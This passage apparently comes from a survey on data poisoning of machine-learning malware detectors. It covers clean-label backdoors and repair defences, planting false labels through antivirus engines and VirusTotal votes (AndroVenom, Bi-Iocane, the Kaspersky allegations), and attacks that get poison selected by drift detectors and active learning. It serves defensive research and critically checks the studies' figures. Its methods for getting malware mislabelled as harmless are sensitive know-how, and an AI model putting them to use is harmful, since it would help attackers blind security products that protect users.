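Nguyen and colleagues summarise their result as a fall in attack success from 100% to almost 0%, but this is true of only some of their tests with Jigsaw Puzzle on Android apps. Across those tests, success fell to between 0.9% and 13%. For Severi and colleagues' common combinations on EMBER, it fell from about 99% to between 15% and 18%, while accuracy on ordinary files fell from about 99% to 96.5%. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the lost accuracy to harmless files that the repaired network flags. Since half of EMBER's test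 files are harmless, the network would wrongly flag about one more harmless file in 20, which is far too many for an antivirus product. On the Android data, accuracy fell from about 98.6% to 96.8%, and more training on the trusted apps recovered between two-fifths and four-fifths of the loss.

Five simpler kinds of fine-tuning left attack success on EMBER above 99%. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to networks reverting to their backdoored state. But they also report that almost 90% of the triggered malware got past a clean network, trained without any poison, so this backdoor was mostly a natural one. Fine-tuning on clean data can't be expected to remove an association that networks learn from clean data, and PBP did so only by making the network more likely than a clean one to flag files as malware. The Jigsaw Puzzle trigger had almost no effect on a clean network, and some of the simpler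 methods also worked against it, at least when the poison rate was high.

Trusted files may be the hardest part to supply. Nguyen and colleagues used 10% of the training data in most tests, which for EMBER means 60,000 files, though about 1,000 apps were enough for Android. Severi and colleagues argue that checking security data requires experts and costs far more than checking photographs, which is why their 2024 defence does without it. When they tried a different repair method on botnet traffic, 1% of trusted data did not stop the attack, and 5% only cut its success from about 65% to 30%. Like Utomo and colleagues, Nguyen and colleagues worked only with tables of features, not real files.

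Xin and colleagues tested two older repair methods on RAMP. Fine-pruning removes the parts of a network that respond least to clean files, on the assumption that they contain the backdoor. It reduced attack success on MalConv from 95% to 89%, with little loss of accuracy. Anti-Backdoor Learning assumes that a network learns poisoned examples faster than clean ones, and isolates the examples the network learns first. RAMP's poisoned files are hard to learn by design, because they look malicious but are labeled harmless. For MalConv, the method isolated none of the 320 poisoned files, left attack success at nearly 100%, and reduced accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 56%. For MalConvGCG, it isolated eight of them and eliminated the backdoor, but accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing.

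## When antivirus verdicts become training labels: copied detections and the AndroVenom study

People who upload files to a threat feed can't choose the labels, which is why malware researchers developed clean-label backdoors. But uploaders may be able to cause false labels by misleading the antivirus engines (the scanning programs inside antivirus products) that do the labelling. Spammers tried to get false labels into Gmail's training data more directly, by reporting spam as legitimate mail.

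### How a vote becomes a label

VirusTotal does not decide whether a file is malware. As *MH-1M* (2025), which describes a collection of 1.34 million Android apps, explains, it reports how many engines flagged the file, such as 34 out of 72. Anyone who builds a training set has to turn that count into a label by choosing a threshold *t*:

$$\text{label}(x) = \text{malicious} \quad \text{if} \quad \sum_{i} v_i(x) \ge t$$

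where $v_i(x)$ is 1 if engine *i* flags the file and 0 if it doesn't. Nobody has settled on a value for *t*. *MH-1M* recommends four, Joyce and colleagues used five, and Anderson and Roth required more than 40. *Maat* (2020), which proposes an automatic way to label Android apps, calls such thresholds subjective. It also warns that the best threshold can change when VirusTotal adds or drops engines.

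A vote is most reliable when the voters make their mistakes independently. Suppose a dataset labels a file as malware when at least five of 70 engines flag it, and each engine wrongly flags 1% of harmless files. If the mistakes are independent, about 7 in 10,000 harmless files get the wrong label. If four engines copy a fifth, each of the fifth engine's mistakes produces five votes, and at least 100 in 10,000 harmless files get the wrong label.

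Real engines are not independent. According to a 2015 Reuters report in iTnews, *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*, security companies license each other's engines, swap malware samples and send suspicious files to services such as VirusTotal. Joyce and colleagues allowed for known business ties when they counted votes, but a dataset builder can't correct for undisclosed copying.

### Kaspersky's test of its rivals

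In 2009 a German computer magazine created a clean file, asked Kaspersky to add a false detection for it, and uploaded it to VirusTotal. Some months later, more than 20 engines flagged it. Securelist's *On the way to better testing* describes how Kaspersky then repeated the test on a larger scale for journalists visiting Moscow in January 2010. The company created 20 clean files, added false detections for ten of them, and uploaded all 20 several times. After ten days, up to 14 other companies flagged the ten files Kaspersky had falsely flagged.

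Securelist admits that some of those companies' detections probably came from overcautious rules in their own products rather than from copying Kaspersky. WeLiveSecurity's *Kaspersky Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010), published by the rival company ESET, points out that several vendors flagged only one or two of the files. Kaspersky's account also gives no results for the ten files it did not falsely flag, which would have shown how often other engines flagged such files when there was no Kaspersky detection to copy.

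Kaspersky blamed the way magazines tested antivirus products. Testers could not examine hundreds of thousands of files by hand, so they too relied on antivirus engines' verdicts to decide which files were malicious. A product that correctly passed a clean file could lose marks because its competitors had flagged that file. Vendors therefore had a commercial reason to copy a verdict even if it was wrong.

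In Securelist's *Cascading false positives*, Magnus Kalkuhl of Kaspersky and David Harley of ESET soon agreed that false detections can spread from one vendor to another and bias comparative tests. They added that Hispasec, the company behind VirusTotal, had never endorsed using the service to validate samples. Yet researchers now routinely use it to label training data.

Dr.Web, another Russian antivirus company, ran a similar test. Its chief executive, Boris Sharov, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that the company had sent slightly modified clean files to a testing laboratory, telling the laboratory they were clean. Seven products flagged the files at first, and half of the products flagged them a week later, although Dr.Web had never done so. Unlike Kaspersky's test, this one didn't begin with a deliberate false detection, so some engines must have made the first mistake themselves.

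### The 2015 allegations

In August 2015, Reuters reported a much more serious claim. Two anonymous former Kaspersky employees said the company had secretly sabotaged rivals for more than ten years, mostly between 2009 and 2013. They said staff added malicious code to copies of common programs and sent them anonymously to VirusTotal. Rivals' products would flag the doctored copy and then, if the clean original looked similar enough, flag that too on customers' computers.

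Kaspersky denied running such a campaign. After another Reuters article later that month, Kaspersky Lab (2015) called the accusations "meritless and simply false". Sharov also doubted the accusations, although Dr.Web was Kaspersky's main competitor in Russia.

There is better evidence that somebody was doctoring files. Dennis Batchelder, who ran Microsoft's anti-malware research, told Reuters that in March 2013 many customers complained that Microsoft's antivirus program had quarantined printer software. Someone had put malicious code into a copy of the software, and the clean version looked similar enough that the program quarantined it too. Over the following months, Batchelder's team found thousands of good files that someone had altered to look bad. AVG's former technology chief described waves of such files about four times a year for four years, and Avast found doctored network drivers.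 Kaspersky said it had also been a victim in November 2012, when someone tricked it into flagging files from the Steam gaming platform and two internet companies.

No company identified the culprit. Reuters had no evidence linking Kaspersky to the printer incident, and an Avast executive suspected malware writers who wanted to have some fun. The evidence that the attacks happened is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the claim about who was behind them.

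### The VirusTotal poisoning case

MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists a 2020 incident called "VirusTotal Poisoning". Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. They traced it to many samples that someone had uploaded to a virus-sharing platform within a short time. The samples contained equivalent text, shared 74% to 98% of their code, and had the same compilation time. Someone had made them from one original, using a program that rewrites code. Some of the variants did not run but still received the family's label.

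An early version of the entry, which survives in Hack Liberty's *added VirusTotal case-study*, goes further, stating that most of the variants would not run and that they "poisoned the dataset" used to recognise the family. Neither version reports a test of any classifier, and ATLAS lists the attacker as unknown. The case shows that a stranger can get many files of doubtful value into shared data under a malware label, but not that the person meant to poison a classifier or that any classifier got worse.

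### A harmless app with a malicious label

In *Trust Under Siege*, Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2025) measure what false labels of this kind can do to a classifier. They present AndroVenom, an attack on Android malware detectors. It targets anyone who trains a classifier on antivirus engines' verdicts, rather than the engines themselves. The 2026 journal version reports the same main results.

An Android app is an archive containing many files. The attacker takes a harmless app and adds a small file that many antivirus engines already recognise as malicious. The added file is inert, so the app works as before, but the engines now flag the whole app. A classifier later trained on the app uses features from other parts of the archive, so its training data pairs a harmless app's features with the label "malicious".

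If φ stands for the program that extracts features, *g* for the engines' vote, *x* for the original app and *x′* for the altered one, then

$$\varphi(x') = \varphi(x), \qquad g(x') \ne g(x)$$

AndroVenom's attacker edits only the file and can't assign its label, but the label is still false. Lan and colleagues argue that this is neither a clean-label attack nor ordinary label flipping, in which the attacker changes the label directly. The effect on the classifier is the same as that of a flipped label. The attack shows that an attacker who doesn't control labelling may still be able to cause false labels.

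A false label also influences training much more than a correct one. If the classifier gives a harmless program a 1% chance of being malicious, the pull on the program's score is 0.99 with the false label and 0.01 with the correct one.

### Would the engines take the bait?

Lan and colleagues started with 20,769 harmless apps from 50 Google Play categories and could unpack and rebuild 97.7% of them without errors. They submitted 160 apps with the added file to VirusTotal. All 160 were flagged, each by an average of 13 of the 62 engines. The paper's introduction gives an average of 20, but the experiment supports 13. As a control, they then submitted all the rebuilt apps without the added file, and no engine flagged any of them.

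Thirteen detections are enough for a "malicious" label at a threshold of four or five, but not at Anderson and Roth's threshold of more than 40. A higher threshold would make the attack harder, but it would also exclude real malware that many products miss.

Lan and colleagues limited the test to 160 apps and asked VirusTotal to delete them afterwards, to avoid poisoning other people's data. They ran a larger test with nine mobile antivirus products on computers without internet access. At least one product flagged each of the 19,067 apps they managed to install. They give the average detection rate as 2%, but one product in nine is 11%, so they may have meant two products. Two detections would fall short of the usual thresholds, although mobile products without internet access have fewer signatures than the engines on VirusTotal.

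### What false labels did to the classifiers

For the poisoning experiments, Lan and colleagues simulated the false labels instead of uploading more files. They used about 40,000 apps, half malicious and half harmless, trained classifiers on 80% of them and tested them on the rest, and repeated this with ten different splits. They used three existing ways of turning an app into features:

- Drebin records which permissions, system functions and network addresses an app contains.
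- MaMaDroid records how often a call to one group of system functions follows a call to another.
- MalScan maps which functions call which others and measures how central each one is in that network.

In the untargeted attack, Lan and colleagues relabelled randomly chosen harmless apps as malicious. The poison rates are percentages of the whole training set, so 1% means 328 apps, or about 2% of the harmless ones. The table shows how much malware each classifier caught when set to flag 0.1% of harmless apps.

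| Features and classifier | No poison | 1% poison | 5% poison | 20% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, linear SVM | 60.1% | 56.9% | 48.1% | 23.4% |
| Drebin, decision trees | 85.2% | 83.9% | 78.1% | 71.8% |
| Drebin, neural network | 54.9% | 43.3% | 14.7% | 7.9% |
| MaMaDroid, random forest | 60.0% | 56.4% | 53.0% | 40.8% |
| MalScan, random forest | 67.8% | 66.0% | 67.0% | 56.2% |

Lan and colleagues summarise the result as a 15% loss of performance at 1% poison when false alarms are rare. That figure doesn't match any single row. At 1% poison, the losses range from 1.3 percentage points for decision trees to 11.6 for the neural network. The neural network lost 20.4 points in a smaller experiment with 1,000 apps, but each split had only 100 harmless test apps, too few to measure a false alarm rate of 0.1%.

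Even in the larger experiment, a false alarm rate of 0.1% means only about four harmless test apps are flagged. Most results therefore vary by several points between splits, and most of the losses at 1% poison are no larger than that variation. At a false alarm rate of 1%, which is easier to measure, no classifier lost more than two points at 1% poison.

Higher poison rates do clear damage, but the attacker needs many more files. A 20% rate means mislabelling about 40% of the harmless training apps. Decision trees were the most accurate classifier throughout. At a 20% poison rate and a 1% false alarm rate, they still caught 91.3% of malware, down from 96.5% before poisoning.

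### Five copies of TikTok

An attacker who wants one particular app blocked needs far fewer files. Lan and colleagues chose TikTok as the target. They made copies of its features with one small change in each, labelled them as malicious, and added them to the training data. Five copies make up 0.015% of the training set. The table shows how often the poisoned classifier flagged the real TikTok across the ten splits.

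| Features and classifier | 5 copies, 1% false alarms | 5 copies, 0.1% false alarms | 100 copies, 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, linear SVM | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Drebin, decision trees | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Drebin, neural network | 80% | 60% | 30% |
| MaMaDroid, random forest | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| MalScan, random forest | 100% | 80% | 100% |

Five files are therefore enough in some settings but not all. The linear SVM never flagged TikTok at the stricter setting, even after training on 1,000 copies. This matters because antivirus products must keep false alarms very low. Performance on other apps changed little at the looser setting, so a vendor's usual accuracy tests would probably miss the attack.

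The experiment covered only one app. A large vendor's goodware probably includes many genuine versions of an app as popular as TikTok, and their correct labels would counteract the false ones. A small developer's app with a single version might be easier to attack. A vendor could also keep a list of trusted digital signatures that overrides the classifier. Lan and colleagues note that altering an app invalidates its original signature, so the doctored copies would not match that list.

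### A defence that costs more than it saves

Each mislabelled app looks like a harmless one, so its label may differ from those of similar files. Lan and colleagues tested a defence based on this idea, called Deep k-NN. It compares a training file's label with the labels of its *k* nearest neighbours, the files with the most similar features, and treats the file as suspect if they disagree.

The defence did little against the attack on TikTok. Lan and colleagues used 100 copies that were close to one another and had the same false label, so each copy's label matched those of its neighbours. The defence might work better against the smallest version of the attack, because its five copies could not form a majority among 11 neighbours, but Lan and colleagues did not test this.

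At a false alarm rate of 1%, the poisoned decision trees and both random forests still flagged TikTok every time, whether *k* was 3 or 11. The defence also made them worse at catching malware, even without poison. With 11 neighbours, detection fell from 85.4% to 70.1% with MaMaDroid and from 88.6% to 78.6% with MalScan.

At the stricter setting, the same three classifiers stopped flagging TikTok when the defence used 11 neighbours, but detection dropped even more. Without poisoning, it fell from 88.2% to 72.6% for decision trees, from 58.9% to 12.1% for MaMaDroid and from 66.8% to 14.3% for MalScan. Part of the apparent protection may come from the classifiers flagging far fewer apps of any kind.

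Results against the untargeted attack were mixed. With 10% poison, a false alarm rate of 0.1% and 11 neighbours, the defence raised the neural network's detection rate by about 20 points but lowered the decision trees' rate by about as much.

Lan and colleagues suggest extracting features from more parts of the app, so that the classifier's input also covers the added file. They also suggest looking for apps with nearly identical features but conflicting labels, which could expose a doctored copy when the original is also in the training data. A person would still have to determine which label is wrong, but only for the conflicting pairs.

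### Getting harmless labels for malware

Adding more features would not necessarily stop later attacks. In *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) criticize AndroVenom for needing a part of the app that the classifier ignores. Their own attack on Windows malware detectors, Bi-Iocane, doesn't need one. It works because an antivirus engine's verdict can depend on a few bytes, whereas a classifier usually judges a file by its overall features. A tiny change can therefore reverse the engine's verdict while barely changing the features.

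Bi-Iocane can disrupt patterns that engines associate with malware, or add them to a harmless program. In tests on 13 engines, one at a time, disrupting the patterns in malware changed the verdict from "malicious" to "harmless" for 91% of files on average. Adding them to harmless programs worked on ten of the engines, with an average success rate of 86%.

On VirusTotal, it was easier to make harmless programs look malicious than to make malware look harmless. Thirty altered harmless programs went from no detections to an average of 25.9, well above most thresholds. Thirty altered malware files dropped from an average of 52.4 detections to 29.4, so they would have kept their "malicious" label under most rules. The voting rule explains much of the difference. Under Joyce and colleagues' rule, an attacker has to fool only five engines to get a harmless file labeled "malicious", but getting malware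 labeled "harmless" requires fooling every engine that would otherwise flag it.

Yang, Wang and colleagues did get "harmless" labels for malware in a smaller simulation that used only their 13 engines. They chose 30 malicious and 30 harmless programs as targets, added up to 100 mislabelled versions of each to the training data, and trained eight different classifiers. With five versions per target, the classifiers misjudged 56% of the original programs on average. With 100 versions, they misjudged 92%, while performance on ordinary files hardly changed. Those versions made up 3.7% of the training data across all 60 targets. The researchers report a poison rate of 0.06%, which counts the versions of only one target. The attack still succeeded 82% of the time against the most effective of six defences.

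The altered files did not have to work, because the classifier only trains on them. A company that ran each file in a sandbox before accepting its label might notice that some no longer worked, as with the ransomware variants in the ATLAS case. But the changes may leave many files working, and running every file takes far more computing power than scanning it.

An attacker who gets malware labelled "harmless" in training data can do a lot of damage. Košťál and Jureček (2026), in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, used five existing programs to alter real Windows malware automatically so that classifiers would miss it. One of their two collections has 44,347 altered files. A classifier trained on EMBER had caught 18,750 of the originals, but 98.4% of those got past it after alteration. When mislabelled files from this collection made up 0.5% of the training data,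 the evasion rate against the retrained classifier rose from 26.1% to 92.8%.

That is a much larger effect than 1% of false labels had on the Android classifiers. The attacks differ in direction and the studies measure different things, but the choice of files is probably another reason. Lan and colleagues mislabelled randomly chosen apps that had little in common. Košťál and Jureček's files came from a few programs that repeatedly make the same kinds of changes, and almost half of the files came from one program. A classifier could learn to treat those changes as signs of goodware, much as it learns a backdoor trigger. If so, the false labels would mainly help malware altered in the same way and might do little for other malware.

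The experiment assumes that the false labels are already in place. On VirusTotal, most of the ten leading products that Košťál and Jureček selected still resisted the altered files, and under Joyce and colleagues' rule a single detection keeps a file out of the goodware. A company that labeled new files with its own classifier would have less protection, because it would add any altered malware the classifier missed to its goodware.

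## Attacking the tools that decide what a malware detector relearns

A company that doesn't trust antivirus products or its own classifier to label new files needs people to label them, which is slow. *Transcending Transcend* (Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020) cites an estimate that an average company can label 80 files a day. *Trident* (2026) describes active learning as the main way to keep up with concept drift when so few files can be labeled. In active learning, the company regularly selects a few new files, has experts label them, and retrains the classifier with those files added.

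A drift detector can select the files used to retrain a malware classifier. It measures how much each new file differs from the training data and sends the most unusual ones to an analyst, because the classifier is most likely to misjudge them. An attacker must then evade both the classifier and the drift detector, but the drift detector may also bring the attacker's files into the training data.

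### CADE's distance score

Yang, Guo and colleagues argue in *CADE* (2021) that a classifier's confidence is a poor measure of drift. The probabilities it assigns to malware and goodware add up to 1, so they show which class a file fits better, not whether it fits either. A file unlike anything in the training data can therefore still get a confident verdict.

CADE instead uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each file's features into a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct the features from them. Training minimises

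$$\mathbb{E}_x\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{i,j}\big[(1-y_{ij})\,d_{ij}^2 + y_{ij}\max(0,\,m-d_{ij})^2\big]$$

The first term penalises poor reconstructions $\hat{x}$. The second compares pairs of files, where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between their compressed versions and $y_{ij}$ is 0 if they belong to the same class and 1 otherwise. This second term pulls files of the same class together and pushes files of different classes apart until $d_{ij}$ is at least $m$.

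CADE then finds the centre of each class and scores a new file by

$$A_i = \frac{|d_i-\tilde{d}_i|}{b \cdot \mathrm{median}_j\,|d_i^{(j)}-\tilde{d}_i|}$$

Here $d_i$ is the file's distance from the centre of class *i*, and $\tilde{d}_i$ is the median distance for that class's training files. The denominator measures how much those distances vary, and *b* is a constant, usually about 1.48. The file's overall score is its lowest score for any class, and CADE flags the file as drifting if that score exceeds 3.5.

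Suppose five harmless files lie 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3 units from the goodware centre. The median distance is 1.0 and the median deviation from it is 0.1, so the denominator is 0.148. A new file 1.6 units away scores 0.6/0.148, or about 4.1. If its malware score is even higher, CADE flags it. Because the formula uses an absolute value, a file exactly at the centre would also look strange, with a score of 6.8.

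A few well-chosen files can greatly change a classifier. One Android classifier's F1 score had fallen to 0.70 on a newer collection of apps. Yang, Guo and colleagues raised it to 0.91 by adding 100 newer apps, selected by CADE and correctly labeled, to its training data. They assumed that nobody had poisoned the training data, and left attacks on CADE to future work.

### Transcendent's credibility and confidence

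Barbero and colleagues' Transcendent calculates the same kind of *p* that Tian and colleagues used. For each class, *p* is the share of the class's training files that fit the class at least as badly as the new file does.

Credibility is the *p* for the class that the classifier predicts, and confidence is 1 minus the highest *p* for any other class. Barbero and colleagues give an example in which the two classes have values of 0.32 and 0.08. If the classifier predicts the first class, credibility is 0.32 and confidence is 0.92. If the values were 0.02 and 0.01, confidence would be 0.99 even though the file resembles neither class, but credibility would be only 0.02. The product of credibility and confidence is about 0.29 for the first file and 0.02 for the second, and a lower product indicates more drift.

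The evaluation of Transcendent, a drift detector, used about 259,000 Android apps from 2014 to 2018, with the first year for training. Over the next four years, the classifier's area under time for the F1 score was between 0.44 and 0.48 without a drift detector. When Transcendent set aside apps with low credibility, the score for the remaining apps was 0.76 to 0.95, depending on the version of Transcendent. It set aside about 26 apps a day, well within the estimated labelling capacity. In two of the three versions, the classifier would have missed all the malware among the apps set aside.

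### Why strange files can help either side

Suppose a volunteer at the garden club reads the 20 strangest messages every Saturday and labels them before the mail filter retrains on Sunday. The lender adds an unusual phrase to a loan advert to get it past the filter. The phrase may also put the advert among those 20 messages, where the volunteer will block it.

The lender could instead start with the made-up seed society's harmless tips. These also look strange, so the volunteer labels them as ham and adds them to the training data ahead of thousands of ordinary messages. After Sunday, an advert that uses the society's name may get past the filter without reaching the volunteer.

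A malware author who wants to plant a backdoor similarly needs the analyst's list to include the poisoned files but not the later malware. The same trigger may achieve both, because the company retrains the drift detector in between. The detector may even be more likely to select the most effective poison, because ranking files by low credibility can pick out the same malware-like goodware that Tian and colleagues chose for its influence on training.

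Drift detectors select unusual files for retraining because they may be new. This conflicts with data sanitisation methods such as Isolation Forest, which remove unusual files because they may be poisoned.

### An attack on both programs

*Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) tests whether malware can get past a classifier and a drift detector together. It uses Bodmas, a collection of Windows programs, and Androzoo, a collection of Android apps, both split by date.

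| | Bodmas | Androzoo |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training period | January 2007 to September 2019 | January to December 2019 |
| Malware and goodware for training | 4,741 and 17,565 | 4,542 and 40,947 |
| Later month | November 2019 | February 2020 |
| Malware and goodware in that month | 2,494 and 3,718 | 406 and 3,697 |

A month separated the two periods to allow for retraining. The classifier was a small neural network, and the drift detector was either CADE or Transcendent. An analyst inspected the 500 most drifted files of the later month and blocked any malware among them. The attack therefore succeeded only if the classifier labeled a malicious file harmless and the file drifted less than those 500.

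The attacker knew a random 10% of the initial training data, trained surrogate models on it, and looked for a single alteration that would disguise any malware. One method looked for an alteration that made malware seem harmless to a surrogate classifier. The other used a surrogate autoencoder to move malware towards the centre of the goodware. The attacker could only increase feature values, and for Windows programs could change only 17 of the 2,381 features.

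In the evasion test, the attacker added the alteration to malware. In the poisoning test, the same alteration was the trigger of a clean-label backdoor, so the attacker first added it to harmless files, which the analyst labelled correctly. Yang, Lie and Papernot averaged the results over 30 runs.

The table shows how often malware got past the classifier alone. For poisoning, the company had added 1,000 poisoned files to the Bodmas training data or 4,000 to Androzoo. The poisoned files made up about 2.8% of the Bodmas data and 4.7% of Androzoo, because the researchers had first repeated malware examples until the classes were equal in size. The sizes for Bodmas are on a scale where 1 is a feature's full range in the training data. The autoencoder columns refer to the smaller of two designs.

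| Size of alteration | Surrogate classifier: evasion | Surrogate classifier: poisoning | Surrogate autoencoder: evasion | Surrogate autoencoder: poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bodmas, 0.25 | 77.7% | 85.5% | 78.5% | 73.7% |
| Bodmas, 0.5 | 97.6% | 99.9% | 92.5% | 84.7% |
| Bodmas, 1 | 100% | 100% | 95.6% | 91.3% |
| Androzoo, 50 features | 72.1% | 87.8% | 72.2% | 87.3% |
| Androzoo, 200 features | 98.3% | 99.9% | 95.3% | 99.8% |

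Larger alterations worked better, but poisoning raised the evasion rate by at most about 16 percentage points, since most of the disguised malware already got past an unpoisoned classifier. These alterations are mostly natural backdoors, like the common combinations that Severi and colleagues used. With the small surrogate autoencoder, poisoning weakened the attack on Bodmas. The number of poisoned files made little difference. When the trigger came from the surrogate classifier, 100 files worked as well as 1,000 on Bodmas, and 500 worked as well as 4,000 on Androzoo.

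### When a good disguise looks like drift

Success rates against the classifier and drift detector together were different. Yang, Lie and Papernot plot them as curves and describe how they change.

Against CADE, enlarging an already large alteration could reduce overall success. On Androzoo, overall success fell for two of the three surrogates when the attacker changed 100 features instead of 50, choosing from the 200 most important. Success against the classifier alone rose slightly, from 72.1% to 74.3% with the surrogate classifier. Overall success could recover when the attacker changed 200 features chosen from the top 1,000, which included more useful ones.

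To see why, suppose the compressed files lie on a line, with goodware around 0, malware around 10 and the classifier's boundary at 5. An attacker alters a malicious program enough to move it from 10 to −20. It is now 25 units inside the harmless side, so the classifier labels it harmless with high confidence. But it is also 20 units from the goodware centre, while goodware is typically 1 unit away. With the variation from the earlier example, CADE would give it a score of about 128 for goodware. It is even further from the malware, so an analyst would probably see it.

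Large changes to real features have a similar effect. At a limit of 1, the attacker can raise several features to the highest values in the training data, even if no real program has all of them. The Enron attacks relied on similar freedom.

Transcendent can give the opposite result for the same file. In this test it measured fit by distance from a boundary between the classes. The disguised malware lies on the goodware side, farther from the boundary than every harmless training file in the example. All of those files therefore fit goodware "at least as badly" as the disguised malware, which makes its credibility 1. No other malware lies that far on the goodware side, so confidence is also 1, and the file looks like perfect goodware.

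This matches what Yang, Lie and Papernot found. Against CADE, large alterations based on the surrogate classifier lost effectiveness faster than those based on a surrogate autoencoder, because they did not account for the distance from the goodware centre. When Transcendent used the same compressed data, large alterations based on the surrogate classifier could do better than the others. Transcendent was much easier to evade on Bodmas when it used the classifier's internal layer instead of an autoencoder, because training had not forced the two classes far apart in that layer, so malware did not have to move as far.

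*Going Proactive and Explanatory Against Malware Concept Drift* (2024) criticises CADE for training its autoencoder separately from the classifier, since the detector may then miss patterns that affect the classifier's decisions. Against this attack, separate training helps because a disguise that works on one model may not work on the other.

### Why more poison can weaken the attack

Adding more poisoned files could also reduce the attack's overall success, both against CADE and against Transcendent when it used an autoencoder. Yang, Lie and Papernot attribute this to crowding. To reconstruct each poisoned file, the autoencoder has to keep their compressed versions distinct. Because there is little room near the goodware centre, it places files with the trigger further out. Malware with the same trigger then ends up further from the centre and looks more like drift.

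Their measurements only partly support this. On Bodmas, one autoencoder compressed files to 8 numbers. As the number of poisoned files increased from 100 to 1,000, the average distance from the goodware centre rose from 1.15 to 2.33 for the trigger from a surrogate autoencoder of the same design, but fell slightly, from 1.77 to 1.67, for the trigger from the surrogate classifier. With a larger autoencoder, which compressed files to 128 numbers, the distance fell for every trigger.

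On Androzoo, the distance increased more in the larger autoencoder than in the smaller one, even though crowding should be worse in the smaller one. For one trigger, as the number of poisoned files rose from 500 to 4,000, the distance rose by 39% in the larger autoencoder and by 5% in the smaller one. Something other than a lack of room probably contributes to the increase.

### If every new training file is poisoned

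To isolate the effect of poisoning, Yang, Lie and Papernot added only the attacker's files when they retrained the classifier and drift detector. In practice, a month's most drifted files would also include new malware and unusual goodware from other people. *More Is Never Less* (2026) uses a more realistic routine for Android apps, which labels the 400 apps with the least certain verdicts each month. To get even 100 apps labelled in a month, an attacker would have to supply a quarter of that selection.

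The assumption makes it easier to get poison into the training data, but doesn't necessarily exaggerate the final success rate. Smaller amounts of poison worked just as well against the classifier and sometimes better against the drift detector. Real new files would also move the goodware centre and change how much the goodware varies, and the experiment doesn't show which effect would be stronger.

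The largest amounts of poison are also hard to reconcile with the analyst's workload. At 500 files a month, 4,000 poisoned files would fill the analyst's whole list for eight months. The attacker could make only about 4,095 poisoned files (10% of the Androzoo goodware), so at that level the rule that the company adds only the "most drifted" poison excludes almost nothing.

Other simplifications favour the defender. The 500 files were 8% of the later month on Bodmas and 12% on Androzoo, and a large company could inspect only a far smaller share of the files it receives. An attacker might also send many strange but harmless files to push malware off the list. Labels may also be wrong, as Lan and colleagues showed with their doctored apps. But an analyst who found one piece of disguised malware might recognise the alteration and search for it in other files.

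Like Utomo and colleagues, the researchers report changes to feature values but no working files. They also measured success on malware from the initial training data, but report similar results for later malware.

### Poison that gets itself selected

Experiments with images suggest that an attacker who knows the selection rule can supply most of the samples chosen for labelling. In one test from *Adversarial Vulnerability of Active Transfer Learning* (2021), a classifier selected 500 images for labelling and chose all 500 poisoned images in the collection. Random selection would have picked only 12.6% of them. Across the experiments, accuracy fell by up to 50 percentage points.

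*Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* (Zhi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combined this with a clean-label backdoor. The attacker started with images the classifier was unsure about, made many small variations of each, added the trigger, and kept the variation the classifier was least sure about. In a test on small photographs, the attacker poisoned 0.5% of the new images, and the system selected 1% of the images in each of ten rounds.

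A rule that chose the most uncertain images selected 89.4% of the poison in the first round, compared with 0.8% for random selection. Nearly half of the first batch was poisoned, although only one in 200 available images was. After ten rounds, the trigger worked 43.7% of the time, compared with 16.4% under random selection. If all the poison had entered in the first round, the rate would have been 46%, so almost all the attack's gain came from getting the poison selected.

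That attacker had full access to the classifier. When Zhi and colleagues had the attacker use a different model, the poison was selected about as often as under random selection, and the backdoor was no more effective than it was with random selection. Two models can be equally accurate but uncertain about different images. The result casts doubt on the assumption that someone who knows only 10% of a company's training data could fill its list. However, malware drift detectors measure strangeness instead of uncertainty, and a very unusual file may score as strange on several models.

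*Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019) describes a defence that makes selection harder to predict by switching randomly between several rules, such as choosing the most uncertain file, the most unusual one, or any file. This reduces how often poison gets in and helps the company find different kinds of new files, but the analyst spends some time on files that teach the classifier little.

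### Updating without an analyst

Some recent systems avoid manual labelling by learning from pseudo-labels, which a model assigns to new files. *LFreeDA* (Li and Bertino, 2025) updates a Windows malware detector this way, without a drift detector. Li and Bertino report that the updated detector performs as well as leading methods that receive correct labels for 300 new files.

This saves work but removes the person whose correct labels limited the attacker in the experiment by Yang, Lie and Papernot. Mistakes can also build up without an attacker. Barbero and colleagues tested DroidEvolver, an Android malware detector that learns from its own classifications. It kept up with drift for most of two years, then deteriorated in the last four months as wrong labels led to more wrong labels. *ADAPT* (2025) calls this problem "self-poisoning" and tries to reduce it by taking into account that malware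 usually changes more than goodware.

An attacker could cause such mistakes deliberately. In *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, Carlini (2021) manipulated models that learn from both labelled and unlabelled examples by adding unlabelled examples equal to 0.1% of the dataset. Carlini points out that people check unlabelled data less carefully because checking it would defeat the purpose of using it.

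A classifier updated only on new files can forget old malware, which attackers can then reuse. *MADAR* (2025) describes this as a "retrograde malware attack". The attacker doesn't have to poison anything, and the attack gets easier with each update unless the company keeps some old examples in the training data. Yang, Lie and Papernot avoided this weakness by retraining from scratch on all the original files. But the stored examples may include poisoned files, and Salish and Kuniyilh (2026), in *Continual Backdoor Training in IoT/CPS*, list stored examples among the ways a backdoor can survive repeated updates in connected devices.

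### Triggering or preventing retraining

Drift detection can also determine when a company retrains its classifier. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) tests a system that retrains only after it detects drift, which saves computation but lets an attacker influence the timing. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) describes how an attacker could send poisoned data when there is no drift to cause a false alarm and unnecessary retraining, or send data that contradicts the new pattern during real drift to keep the classifier from learning it.

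An attacker may also be able to prevent the drift alarm. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) shows that data can change in ways that commonly used drift tests miss. A company that retrains only after an alarm would then keep using an outdated classifier.

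## What the attacks imply for security systems that must keep learning

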